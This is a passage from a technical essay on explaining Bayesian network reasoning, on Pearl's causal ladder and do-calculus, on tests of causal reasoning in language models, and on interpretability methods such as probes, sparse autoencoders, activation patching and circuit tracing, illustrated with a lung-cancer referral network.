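This result covers the worst case, and computers handle many large networks easily. A person still can't check the answer by hand without repeating most of the calculation. A program could print its intermediate steps, as MYCIN did, but a Bayesian network's steps would be tables of numbers for groups of variables, which would mean little to a doctor. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to select the parts of an inference that a reader needs.

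### The most probable explanation

One approach ignores the steps and looks for the most probable explanation, the likeliest set of values for all the variables that nobody has observed. Take the breathless smoker with a positive X-ray, whose probability of cancer is 24.4%. His pollution level and cancer status are unknown, which leaves four possibilities:

- low pollution, no cancer: 68.2%
- low pollution, cancer: 20.6%
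- high pollution, no cancer: 7.4%
- high pollution, cancer: 3.8%

The most probable explanation is that the patient lives in an area with low pollution and doesn't have cancer. That is correct, but it would be a poor reason to send him home, and the clinic's policy is to refer him.

Lacave and Díez point out that these methods don't try to show why the most probable explanation beats the others. The basic version also assigns a value to every variable, including ones that have nothing to do with the user's question. Finding the most probable explanation is NP-hard, as *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves. It also may not be what people want from an explanation. In *Evaluating Computational Models of Explanation Using Human Judgments*, two of the three rival methods matched people's judgements better.

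### Ranking the findings

INSITE, the program that Suermondt and Cooper tested on ALARM, explains why the findings changed a particular probability. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) describes how INSITE removes one finding at a time, recalculates the probability and measures the change. For the breathless smoker, removing the X-ray lowers the probability of cancer from 24.4% to 6.7%. Removing smoking lowers it to 10.3%, and removing shortness of breath to 12.9%. The X-ray is therefore the most influential finding, followed by smoking and then shortness of breath.

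INSITE next checks whether each finding supports the overall change or conflicts with it. It then traces the paths from the important findings to the conclusion and drops any path containing a variable whose probability hardly changes. The user decides how small a change to ignore.

But removing findings one at a time can mislead. If two tests provide nearly the same information, removing either makes little difference, so both can look unimportant even though the conclusion depends on them. INSITE can also remove findings in groups, but the number of possible groups doubles with every extra finding.

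Kyrimi and colleagues adapted the method for emergency doctors, who have no time to adjust settings. Their program lowers the threshold for importance automatically until at least half of the findings pass it. They used it with a network that predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, in injured patients. The explanation has three levels, and in one case they were:

1. **The important findings.** The patient has an 11% risk. The findings that raise it include a low coma score, blood in the chest and a high-energy injury. Those that lower it include good blood pressure and the absence of a long bone fracture.
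2. **The unobserved variables in between.** The supply of oxygen to the tissues is probably normal (95%), and there is a 49% probability that the injuries are severe.
3. **How the findings affect those variables.** Good blood pressure supports a normal oxygen supply, for instance, while blood in the chest counts against it.

The program chooses the second-level variables from the target's parents, its children and the children's other parents. It keeps the unobserved ones that lie on an open path from the important findings. These variables help a doctor see why the risk is close to average. The patient may be badly injured, but his tissues are probably still getting oxygen.

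Some of the program's wording is easy to misread. A "14% increase" in risk means a rise from just under 10% to 11%, not 14 percentage points. The program also labels a finding "very important" if removing it alone changes the result more than removing all the findings together, which can happen when the other findings have the opposite effect.

### Explaining the paths

Other methods show how evidence travels through the network. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-Based Approaches to Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 1990) proposes two. The first traces only whether each probability rises or falls. For example, a positive X-ray makes cancer more likely, which makes smoking more likely. This is easy to follow, but if two paths push a probability in opposite directions, the reader can't tell which is stronger. The second method gives alternative causal stories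 that would account for the evidence.

Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, add numbers to the paths. A factor argument is a path, or a set of joined paths, from the findings to the variable of interest. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It finds the paths from each finding to the target.
2. It calculates how much each step along a path changes the odds of the next variable.
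3. It checks whether the paths act independently. If they do, it presents them separately, and otherwise it joins them.
4. It ranks the resulting arguments by their effect on the target and puts the strongest into words.

The third step matters when the effect of one finding depends on another. Suppose C is true exactly when A and B are both true, and A and B each have an independent 50% chance of being true. C starts with odds of 1 to 3. Learning that A is true triples the odds, and so does learning that B is true. Treating these as separate arguments would multiply the odds by nine, giving C a probability of 75%, but C is certain once both are known to be true. The algorithm therefore presents A and B as one argument.

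Sevilla and colleagues give an example from a larger lung disease network, which has a variable for "tuberculosis or cancer". In simpler words, the generated text is:

> The X-ray is abnormal and the patient has no tuberculosis. The abnormal X-ray makes "tuberculosis or cancer" strongly more likely. Together with the absence of tuberculosis, this makes lung cancer strongly more likely.

A reader can check each sentence against the graph. The word "strongly" is less reliable because it describes the change in the odds rather than the final probability. On the paper's scale, a positive X-ray in the referral network makes cancer "strongly more likely", although the probability rises only from 1.2% to 5.0%.

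The arguments also only approximate the inference. Sevilla and colleagues compared them with message passing on seven networks of 5 to 37 variables. The two methods ranked probabilities in nearly the same order, but their probabilities differed by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the arguments tended to overstate the strength of the evidence. Because the algorithm becomes much slower on larger networks, Sevilla and colleagues recommend it for networks of around 20 variables. MYCIN's HOW command showed the rules the engine had run, whereas a factor argument is a readable reconstruction of a calculation that took a different form.

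### What experts include in their explanations

Researchers can also judge these explanations by comparing them with those experts give. Kyrimi and colleagues asked 16 clinicians to assess ten cases and rank the information they had relied on. In 71% of the 160 responses, the program's explanation included at least half of the factors the clinician had named. This comparison favours the program, because it lists at least half of the findings anyway and the researchers didn't penalise it for extra ones.

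Tešić and Hahn, in *Human-Generated Explanations of Inferences in Bayesian Networks* (2020), asked experts to explain a network's inferences in their own words. They concluded that these explanations showed limitations in existing explanation algorithms and gave developers concrete examples to imitate.

A good human explainer also adapts to the listener. Lacave and Díez note that someone who knows about prior odds needs a very different explanation from someone who has never heard of them, but many of the methods they reviewed don't adapt to the user in this way. Users also can't ask for clarification when an explanation comes from a fixed template.

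### Using language models to explain the inference

When explaining a Bayesian network, large language models can adapt their wording and answer follow-up questions, but they can also describe a calculation that the network never made. Keppens, in *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios* (2026), tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on networks for criminal evidence, asking it to calculate and explain a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect is guilty than if he is innocent.

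In one case, investigators first found material on the suspect that matched the victim, then material on the victim that matched the suspect. The correct ratio for the second match is about 18, because the first match already makes contact between the two people likely. In nearly half of 100 runs, GPT-5.4 gave a ratio of about 390, which would be right only if nobody had found the first match. In a typical wrong answer, it also said that the first match made no difference and invented a reason. The explanation was fluent, and a reader who didn't know the correct ratio would have had little reason to doubt it.

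Keppens then had ordinary software calculate the probabilities and the ratio, gave the results to the model and told it not to recalculate them. All the ratios were then correct. This approach makes sense, but it guarantees only that the numbers are correct. Keppens counted numerical errors over repeated runs but judged the wording from selected examples, so we don't know how often the stated reasons are wrong.

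Correct numbers can also come with an unhelpful explanation. In another network, a juror learns, after acquitting a defendant, that he has committed earlier offences. The ratio is 0.66, so this is slight evidence of innocence. Given only the probabilities and the ratio, GPT-5.4 mostly restated them. When Keppens also supplied messages showing how each variable affected its neighbours, the model often identified the explaining away. A guilty person usually faces charges because of hard evidence, but there is rarely any against an innocent person, so a criminal record becomes a likelier reason for the charge.

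## Which systems can say what an action in the world would do?

So far, the referral network has answered questions about what a doctor should expect after observing something. A doctor choosing a treatment, or a health service planning a campaign against smoking, needs to know what would happen if someone changed something. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did much to develop Bayesian networks, sorts such questions into three levels, which make up the causal ladder. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe the levels as seeing, doing and imagining:

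| Level | General question | Example from the referral network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seeing | What goes with what? | If a patient's X-ray is positive, how likely is she to be short of breath? |
| 2. Doing | What would an intervention do? | If everyone stopped smoking, how many people would have cancer? |
| 3. Imagining | What would have happened in this case? | This patient has cancer and is short of breath. Would she be breathless without the cancer? |

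### Seeing an X-ray result and setting it

Suppose the arrows in the referral network stand for causes, so that changing a variable can change only the variables further down its arrows. As before, seeing a positive X-ray raises the probability of shortness of breath from 30.4% to 31.8%. Now suppose a faulty machine makes every X-ray positive. The result no longer depends on whether the patient has cancer, so the modeller deletes the arrow from cancer to the X-ray and leaves the rest of the network alone. The two calculations are:

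> P(breath | X-ray positive) = 0.65 × 0.0503 + 0.30 × 0.9497 = 31.8%
>
> P(breath | do(X-ray = positive)) = 0.65 × 0.0116 + 0.30 × 0.9884 = 30.4%

Both average the same two rates of breathlessness, 65% for people with cancer and 30% for people without it. The first weights them by how common cancer is among people with positive X-rays, and the second by how common it is among everyone.

The second calculation is an example of the back-door formula, which Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gives for the effect of X on Y:

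> P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z)

The symbol Σ_z means a sum over all values of Z, which can be one variable or several. A back-door path is any path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X, such as X-ray ← cancer → breath. The formula works if Z blocks every such path and contains nothing that X affects. Cancer meets both conditions here. Smoking has no arrows pointing into it, so its effect needs no adjustment. If everyone stopped smoking, the share of people with cancer would fall from 1.2% to 0.29%, the tables' figure for non-smokers.

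Ignoring the difference between observing an action and taking it can make a harmful treatment look helpful. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a drug that doctors give mainly to patients with high blood pressure. In their model, the only people with high blood pressure are those with a natural resistance to the disease, so the drug mostly goes to patients who would probably have survived anyway. Among treated patients, 74% survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. But if doctors gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to nobody.

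### The three rules of do-calculus

The back-door formula requires data on the variables that block the back-door paths, and often nobody has measured them. It may still be possible to calculate the effect another way. An effect is identifiable if the graph and the observed probabilities together determine its value. Equivalently, any two models that satisfy the assumptions and give the same observed probabilities must also give the same effect (Pearl, 2012, *The Do-Calculus Revisited*).

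Do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting an expression that contains "do" until only observed probabilities remain. In the rules, X, Y, Z and W are disjoint sets of variables, and "separate" means d-separate.

1. **Dropping an observation.** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X. In words, once someone has set X, a reader can ignore Z if it provides no further information about Y.
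2. **Exchanging an action for an observation.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z. In words, setting Z is as good as seeing it if every back-door path from Z to Y is blocked.
3. **Dropping an action.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows into Z(W). Here Z(W) means the variables in Z that have no path along the arrows to any variable in W, once the arrows into X are gone. In words, a reader can ignore the setting of Z if it has no remaining way to affect Y.

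Rule 3 gives the X-ray result in one step. Without the arrow from cancer, nothing connects the X-ray to breathing, so P(breath | do(X-ray = positive)) equals P(breath), which is 30.4%.

### Smoking, tar and a hidden gene

Pearl's 1995 paper uses the rules on a harder problem. Suppose that an unobserved gene makes people crave nicotine and also gives them lung cancer, as some people have argued. This creates a back-door path, smoking ← gene → cancer, and nobody can adjust for a gene they haven't observed. Suppose also that researchers can measure the tar in people's lungs, that smoking causes cancer only through tar, and that the gene has no direct effect on tar. The causal chain is then smoking → tar → cancer, and the effect of smoking can be worked out as follows:

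1. Split the effect by whether there is tar in the lungs. P(cancer | do(smoking)) is the sum, over both possibilities, of P(tar | do(smoking)) × P(cancer | tar, do(smoking)).
2. Use Rule 2 to replace P(tar | do(smoking)) with P(tar | smoking). The only back-door path from smoking to tar goes through the gene and then cancer, where two arrows meet and block it.
3. Use Rule 2 again to turn "tar" into "do(tar)" in the other factor. Then use Rule 3 to drop do(smoking), because smoking can't affect cancer once someone has fixed the tar. This leaves P(cancer | do(tar)).
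4. Find P(cancer | do(tar)) with the back-door formula. The back-door path is tar ← smoking ← gene → cancer, and adjusting for smoking blocks it.

Putting the pieces together gives the front-door formula, where X is smoking, Z is tar and Y is cancer:

> P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) × Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) × P(x′)

The gene has disappeared from the formula. Some invented numbers show what the formula does. Suppose half of the population smokes, and a survey finds:

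| | Have tar in their lungs | Cancer rate with tar | Cancer rate without tar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| Non-smokers | 10% | 3% | 1% |

Overall, 5.8% of smokers and 1.2% of non-smokers have cancer, a difference of 4.6 percentage points. Averaging over smokers and non-smokers gives the effect of tar. Cancer would affect 4.5% of people if everyone had tar in their lungs and 2.5% if nobody did. If everyone smoked, 90% would have tar, so the cancer rate would be 0.9 × 4.5% + 0.1 × 2.5% = 4.3%. If nobody smoked, it would be 2.7%. Smoking therefore accounts for 1.6 points of the difference, and the gene for the other 3.

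The answer depends on the assumptions about tar. If smoking also causes cancer by a route other than tar, the formula gives the wrong number, and no one could detect the mistake from the survey.

### Effects that no method can identify

Without the measurements of tar, the effect of smoking in this example is not identifiable. The referral tables give a cancer rate of 3.2% for smokers and 0.29% for non-smokers. In one model, smoking causes the whole difference, so quitting would lower a smoker's risk to 0.29%. In another, a gene makes people smoke and gives them a 3.2% risk whether they smoke or not, so quitting would not change their risk. Both models match the records exactly, and more records of the same kind would not show which is right.

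Randomised trials can have a similar problem. Suppose a coin toss decides which patients are offered treatment, but the patients choose whether to take it. Hidden factors, such as general health, may affect both their choice and their recovery. Statisticians call the coin toss an instrument, because it affects who takes the treatment and has no other connection to recovery. Pearl shows that even with an instrument, the graph and data usually give only a range for the treatment's effect. A single number requires a further assumption, such as a linear effect.

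In 1995, Pearl did not know whether the three rules could find every identifiable effect. Two papers from 2006, both posted online in 2012, settled this. Huang and Valtorta proved in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012) that they can. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, extended the proof to effects among people with a particular observed characteristic. So if the rules can't remove every "do" from an expression, the effect isn't identifiable from that graph and observational data. Shpitser and Pearl also note that every effect is identifiable when there are no hidden common causes, as in the referral network.

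Later work has refined these results. *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (2023) gives a counterexample to a 2006 shortcut that uses a pattern in the graph to recognise unidentifiable effects. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (2026) shows that the rules of do-calculus are not sufficient for a newer problem called universal identifiability.

### Why a Bayesian network is not enough for the third level

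Consider a patient who has cancer and is short of breath. Would she be breathless if she didn't have cancer? The network's tables give the rate of breathlessness as 65% with cancer and 30% without, and with causal arrows these are also the rates that would follow from giving people cancer or preventing it. That still doesn't answer the question, because the tables don't show how the same person would respond in both situations. Here are two ways to divide up the population that fit the tables:

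| Type of person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Breathless with or without cancer | 30% | 0% |
| Breathless only with cancer | 35% | 65% |
| Breathless only without cancer | 0% | 30% |
| Never breathless | 35% | 5% |

In both models, 65% of people would be breathless if they had cancer, and 30% would be if they did not. In Model A, 35 of every 65 breathless cancer patients would breathe normally without the disease, so the probability that this patient would is 54%. In Model B, that probability is 100%. Mixtures of the two models give every value in between.

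Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this quantity the probability of necessity and give general formulas for its limits. When there is no hidden common cause, and the effect is at least as common with the cause as without it, the limits are:

> lowest value = (P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)) / P(effect | cause)
>
> highest value = the smaller of P(effect | cause) and P(no effect | no cause), divided by P(effect | cause)

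For this patient, the lowest value is (0.65 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 54%, and the highest is 0.65 / 0.65 = 100%. These limits are as narrow as the data allow. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, prove similar limits for variables with any finite number of values.

With the extra assumption that cancer never relieves breathlessness, nobody belongs to the third type in the table, which leaves only Model A and an answer of 54%. Most doctors would probably accept this assumption, but it describes how individual people respond, which the network cannot represent. A structural causal model can, because its equations can include unobserved factors such as which of the four types a person is. In *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on the ladder, Pearl says that causal Bayesian networks can answer questions about interventions, but that counterfactual questions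 about the world require structural equations or knowledge of their properties.

The difference matters in court, where judges have often accepted that a chemical "more probably than not" caused a particular person's illness if exposure more than doubles the rate of the disease. Tian and Pearl show that this standard is cautious if there are no hidden common causes, because a more than doubled rate then puts the probability of necessity above 50%. The ratio for breathlessness is 0.65 / 0.30, or about 2.2, so the cancer would just meet the standard.

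### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general result behind these examples, the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every structural causal model, the answers at one level of the ladder do not determine all the answers at the next. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. In one exception, Y always copies X exactly, so observations and experiments together determine the answers to the counterfactual questions. But observations alone never determine the answers to every question about interventions.

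Their example has two variables, whether a patient gets a treatment and whether she recovers. In the records, half of the patients get the treatment, and half of each group recover, so the treatment looks useless. In one model that fits these records, two independent coin tosses decide treatment and recovery, and the treatment is useless. In another, two coin tosses together decide whether a patient gets the treatment and how she would respond to it. A quarter of patients would recover only with the treatment, but these patients never get it. Treating everyone would therefore raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, even though this model produces the same records as the first.

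The theorem means that something besides the data, such as a graph, has to supply the missing information. With that information, it is still possible to learn about causes from observations, as the front-door formula does. This need isn't specific to Pearl's approach. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the three main frameworks in the field, describes causal inference in general as needing assumptions beyond those for studying associations.

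### Why learned arrows may not be causes

The same problem affects Bayesian networks that an algorithm has learned from data. Suppose a hospital's records contain only X-ray results, cancer diagnoses and shortness of breath. Two networks fit these records equally well:

- **X-ray ← cancer → breath.** Making every X-ray positive leaves the cancer rate at 1.2%.
- **X-ray → cancer → breath.** Making every X-ray positive raises the cancer rate to 5.0%.

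Anyone who knows what an X-ray is will reject the second network, but an algorithm that only compares networks with the records cannot rule it out. Both networks give the same answers to questions about seeing, so for those questions it doesn't matter which one the algorithm picks.

Data on more variables can help determine which way the arrows point. In the full referral network, the explaining away between pollution and smoking indicates that both have arrows into cancer. If there are no hidden common causes and no coincidental independences, a large enough set of records determines the direction of all four arrows. Bareinboim and colleagues note that assumptions like these often make it possible to recover parts of a causal graph. But a hidden gene that causes both smoking and cancer would produce the same pattern in the records as a direct effect of smoking, so an algorithm that allows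 for hidden causes can't confirm the arrow from smoking to cancer.

### Interventions in rules and neural networks

Most diagnostic rules run from symptoms to causes, which is the wrong direction for predicting what an action will do. For example, the rule "if the patient is short of breath, there is some evidence of cancer" is sensible for diagnosis. But if someone used it to predict the effects of treatment, an inhaler that relieves breathlessness would appear to protect against cancer.

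Rules can predict the effects of an intervention if someone writes causal knowledge into them. Model A, for instance, amounts to the rule that a person is breathless if she is always breathless, or if she has cancer and belongs to the type that cancer makes breathless. To work out the effect of an intervention, the program removes every rule that sets the variable being changed, enters the new value as a fact and runs the remaining rules. A structural causal model does the same with its equations. Swartout's XPLAIN also derived its advice from a model of causes.

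A neural network trained on patient records learns associations, whatever its size. In the drug example, it would predict survival rates of 74% with the drug and 32% without, and a doctor who treated this as advice would prescribe a harmful drug. Changing an input and watching the output shows how the program responds, but not how the patient would. The same distinction matters when advising people refused by a system. Researchers can also intervene on a network's activations, but this answers questions about the network. A system that learns by acting and observing the results is better placed because it collects data about interventions directly.

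Neural networks can also replace the equations in a structural causal model. In *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021), Xia and colleagues call the result a neural causal model. For the referral example, one small network would calculate cancer from smoking, pollution and a random number, another would calculate the X-ray result from cancer and a random number, and so on. To set the X-ray result, a user would replace its network with a fixed value. Xia and colleagues prove that these models can represent anything that structural causal models can. Because they are so flexible, two neural causal models can match the same records but predict different results for an intervention. Once researchers build in the constraints from a causal graph, they can use the models to determine which effects are identifiable and estimate those effects.

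Given the first of the two graphs for the hospital records, a rule program, a Bayesian network and a neural causal model would all predict that setting every X-ray to positive leaves the rate of breathlessness at 30.4%. Given the second, all three would predict 31.8%. The error comes from the arrow in the graph, so switching to another type of system would not remove it.

### Causal reasoning in language models

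Large language models are a special case because they learn from text, which includes reports of experiments and statements that smoking causes cancer. In a 2023 interview in Amstat News, a magazine for statisticians, Pearl said that the ladder's limits no longer hold for these models because their training text may contain information from the second and third levels. His claim is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns systems that have only lower-level data.

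Zečević and colleagues, in *Causal Parrots*, accept that the training text contains causal facts but argue that language models merely reproduce them. Pearl's point doesn't settle whether they are right, since a model could reproduce the fact that smoking causes cancer without being able to work out the effect of an unfamiliar intervention. Researchers have tried to test that ability directly.

CLadder, a widely used test, has about 10,000 questions from all three levels of the ladder. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains that a program calculates each answer from a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, and templates turn the graph and the question into ordinary language. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that the questions include the graph and all the necessary numbers. CLadder therefore tests whether a model can carry out a causal calculation, not whether it can find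 the right assumptions.

High scores on CLadder may not show that a model reasons about causes. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that methods with no formal causal reasoning can do well on it. On CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names, leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is about what guessing would achieve and 29 to 44 points below their CLadder scores. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 79.1% on CounterBench after training only on superficial features of the questions' wording. This weakens CounterBench as a test, since a model could apparently score well without reasoning about causes. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also describes language models as brittle on counterfactual questions despite strong results on other reasoning tests.

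More recent tests give models data and tools. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) generated 953 fictional scenes, each with a story, a data table and a hidden structural causal model. They tested twelve models, which could write and run code. The correct response was to decline to estimate an effect if the graph implied by the story did not identify it.

Every model recovered the graph from the story almost perfectly, but they differed much more in working out which conclusions it supported. On the more realistic of the two exams, pass rates for tasks with a single correct answer, including those where the model should decline, ranged from 59% for Gemma 4 26B to 96% for GPT-6 Astra. The most common reasoning error was to treat an effect as identifiable when it wasn't, usually because the story contained an instrument. In one scene, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and an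 unmeasured property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy is an instrument, like the coin toss in the treatment trial, so the graph alone doesn't determine the effect of irrigation. Models that answered nearly every identifiable question correctly still declined only about half of the unidentifiable ones.

In these scenes, the story supplies the causal assumptions. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find causes by experiment. A model is given a failing system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, and 15 experiments to find which of about 25 controls will fix it. The controls have realistic names, but their causal roles are assigned at random, so facts learned from text are of little use. To pass, the model must recommend a fix that works and correctly explain the cause of the failure.

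GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in fewer than 4%, although it was among the best models on a companion test that specified the causal question in advance. No model fixed more than 6% of systems that had two independent causes of failure. Part of the difficulty was keeping track of evidence, because each turn showed only the latest result and the model's own notes. When Chen and colleagues supplied the full history, Astra's pass rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%.

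Recitation is unlikely to explain Astra's results, because there was no relevant fact to recite. But the results may not have required much causal reasoning. A simple script ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them. It fixed 51% of the systems, and Astra fixed 53%. Astra could often explain the failures well, which the script could not. On this evidence, the best models can learn about causes by experimenting but are not much better than systematic trial and error at finding repairs.

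The results also suggest using language models to turn a description into a graph and ordinary software to work out what follows from it. Language models are good at the first task but less reliable at the second, whereas software can apply the rules of do-calculus without error. Bareinboim (2025) calls such a program a causal inference engine. A user enters a question, causal assumptions and data, and the program determines whether the assumptions and data are enough to answer the question. This division of work resembles Keppens's method, in which ordinary software calculates the probabilities before a language model explains them. A doctor could check the graph herself and object to an arrow. She would need to check it because observational studies usually can't test the assumptions in a causal graph, as Pearl warned in 1995.

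## How much of a deep network's computation can be read, and how is a reading tested?

Researchers who have a deep network's weights can record every activation, set any of them to a new value and let the program finish. No hidden common cause can distort the result, because they have access to every number the program uses. They can measure the effect of an intervention directly, so they rarely need do-calculus. Researchers who study smoking, by contrast, need a causal graph because they can't rerun a person's life with one thing changed.

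The hard part is choosing the variables, because activations, unlike smoking and cancer, don't already have names, and there are a great many of them. A language model alternates between attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and blocks of units like those in the referral example. Researchers call these units neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports that even small language models, with two to four billion weights, have about 229,000 to 350,000 neurons.

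A slightly larger network for the clinic shows why the choice matters. It has two units, A and B, between the inputs and the decision. Each finding again counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

> A = smoker + breath
>
> B = smoker + breath − 1, or 0 if that is negative
>
> Refer if X-ray + A − B is at least 2

| The patient | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither smokes nor is short of breath | 0 | 0 | 0 |
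| has one of the two signs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| has both signs | 2 | 1 | 1 |

This network makes the same eight decisions as the one-line rule. But the condition "smokes or is short of breath" corresponds to the difference between A and B rather than to a single unit, so a reader who examined the units one at a time could miss it.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a labelled property from a network's activations. Researchers use it to test whether the activations contain enough information to recover that property.

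Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a probe for sentiment. Researchers run a language model on texts labelled as positive or negative, record the activations at layer 12 and fit this formula:

> probability that the text is positive = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are the numbers the researchers fit, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. If the probe classifies 92% of new texts correctly, a simple classifier can recover sentiment from layer 12, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information.

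In the small network, for instance, a reader can tell from unit B's value with perfect accuracy whether a patient has both signs, but the network's decisions don't depend on whether a patient has one sign or two, because the difference between A and B is 1 in both cases.

Joshi and colleagues recount a similar case with BERT, an older language model. A probe could identify parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy, but other researchers then found that similar probes could also learn random labels. When researchers removed the information the part-of-speech probes relied on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

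A probe can still be a useful detector, since a detector only has to be accurate. But it may rely on something that happens to correlate with the property in its training texts, and probes often fail when the texts change.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find properties that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a way to get candidates without labels. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, and then to rebuild the original activations from those features. Training minimises:

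> (rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

A larger λ pushes training towards using fewer features at a time. Researchers then look at the texts in which a feature is active and name the feature, or have a language model describe it.

Sparse autoencoders became popular because many single neurons respond to seemingly unrelated concepts. For this reason, Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The standard example was a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. A sparse autoencoder was meant to separate the concepts again.

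However, a short description of the activations may not include the variable that matters. In the small network, the features "exactly one sign" and "both signs" can describe every patient, and at most one is active for each patient. This description is sparser than one using A and B, and its features are easy to name, but neither is the rule's condition, "smokes or is short of breath".

The list of features also depends on the size of the autoencoder. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model, then inserted features from a larger one into a smaller one. About a third of the larger one's features contained information missing from the smaller one. Features from the larger one also broke down into combinations of features from the smaller one. If there were a single correct list, the larger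 autoencoder should mostly have added features to the smaller one's list.

Lin and Liu conclude that crediting a behaviour to an individual feature is unjustified unless such a list exists. That seems right for claims about the model's own concepts, though a feature can still be useful for finding relevant texts. A convincing description of the feature isn't enough either, because automated descriptions can get high scores even for random structure, as Joshi and colleagues point out.

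### Activation patching

Probes and sparse autoencoders summarise what happens in ordinary runs. Activation patching involves an intervention:

1. Run the network on a clean input and on a corrupted version that should change the answer.
2. Copy one component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run.
3. Let the network finish, and measure how much its output changes.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with the text "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to", which a language model should complete with "John". The corrupted version swaps the names. If a researcher copies one attention head's activation from the corrupted run into the original run and the answer moves from "John" towards "Mary", she knows that changing this head affects the answer on sentences like these.

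The researcher doesn't know that the head is the mechanism, because another part of the network might have the same effect. Lin and Liu list assumptions that researchers need for the stronger claim but rarely state. One is that the chosen components cover every causal pathway, and another is that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway.

The small network shows how a patch can mislead. If we copy the value of A from a patient with both signs into the run for a patient with a negative X-ray and neither sign, A becomes 2 and B stays 0. The total is then 2, so the network recommends referral despite the negative X-ray. The program does behave this way, but no real patient produces that combination of A and B, so the result is little evidence of how the network decides real cases.

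Lin and Liu describe a case of this kind published in 2024. Makelov and colleagues patched a direction (a weighted combination of activations) that appeared to be the right one for a known feature. The model's behaviour changed as expected, but patching a second direction, at right angles to the first, produced the same change. The researchers therefore could not tell from the experiment which direction the behaviour depended on.

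### Circuit tracing

A circuit is a small set of a network's components, with the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers trace a circuit by finding which components matter and how their effects pass from one to the next. Patching every component one by one is slow, so they often use approximations that score all the components at once.

Li and Subramani traced circuits for six tasks, including addition and Boolean logic, in five small language models. For each task they took 1,000 examples and did the following:

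1. They scored every component on every example, by multiplying how much its activation differed between the clean and corrupted inputs by how sensitive the answer was to that activation.
2. They kept the top 10% of components for each example.
3. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the examples.
4. They switched off the circuit by setting its activations to zero, and compared the damage with that from switching off a random set of the same size and type.

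They did this for whole components (attention heads and blocks of neurons) and then for individual neurons. They repeated the work with a second scoring method.

Circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples. In the median case, the task's circuit covered 89% of an individual example's circuit with one scoring method and 78% with the other. For most tasks, but not Boolean logic, switching off the task's circuit did more damage than switching off the random set.

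But these circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with the second scoring method. Circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same blocks of neurons. A researcher who had found only the addition circuit might easily have mistaken it for an explanation of how the model adds.

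Neuron circuits had the opposite problem. They were specific, since switching off a task's own neurons did far more damage than switching off another task's, but they covered only about 4% of the neurons that mattered in a typical example. The neurons important for one sum are mostly different from those important for the next.

Changing the scoring method could also alter a circuit more than changing the task. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of the components that appeared in either circuit, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had 56% in common.

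A MYCIN rule had the same content in every consultation that used it. Li and Subramani found evidence that whole components are too coarse a unit for explaining how a language model does a particular task, and that neurons are too fine. Using sparse features instead didn't solve the problem in their preliminary tests.

### The return to single neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the view that single neurons are mostly unreadable. He had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now argues that he and others misread it.

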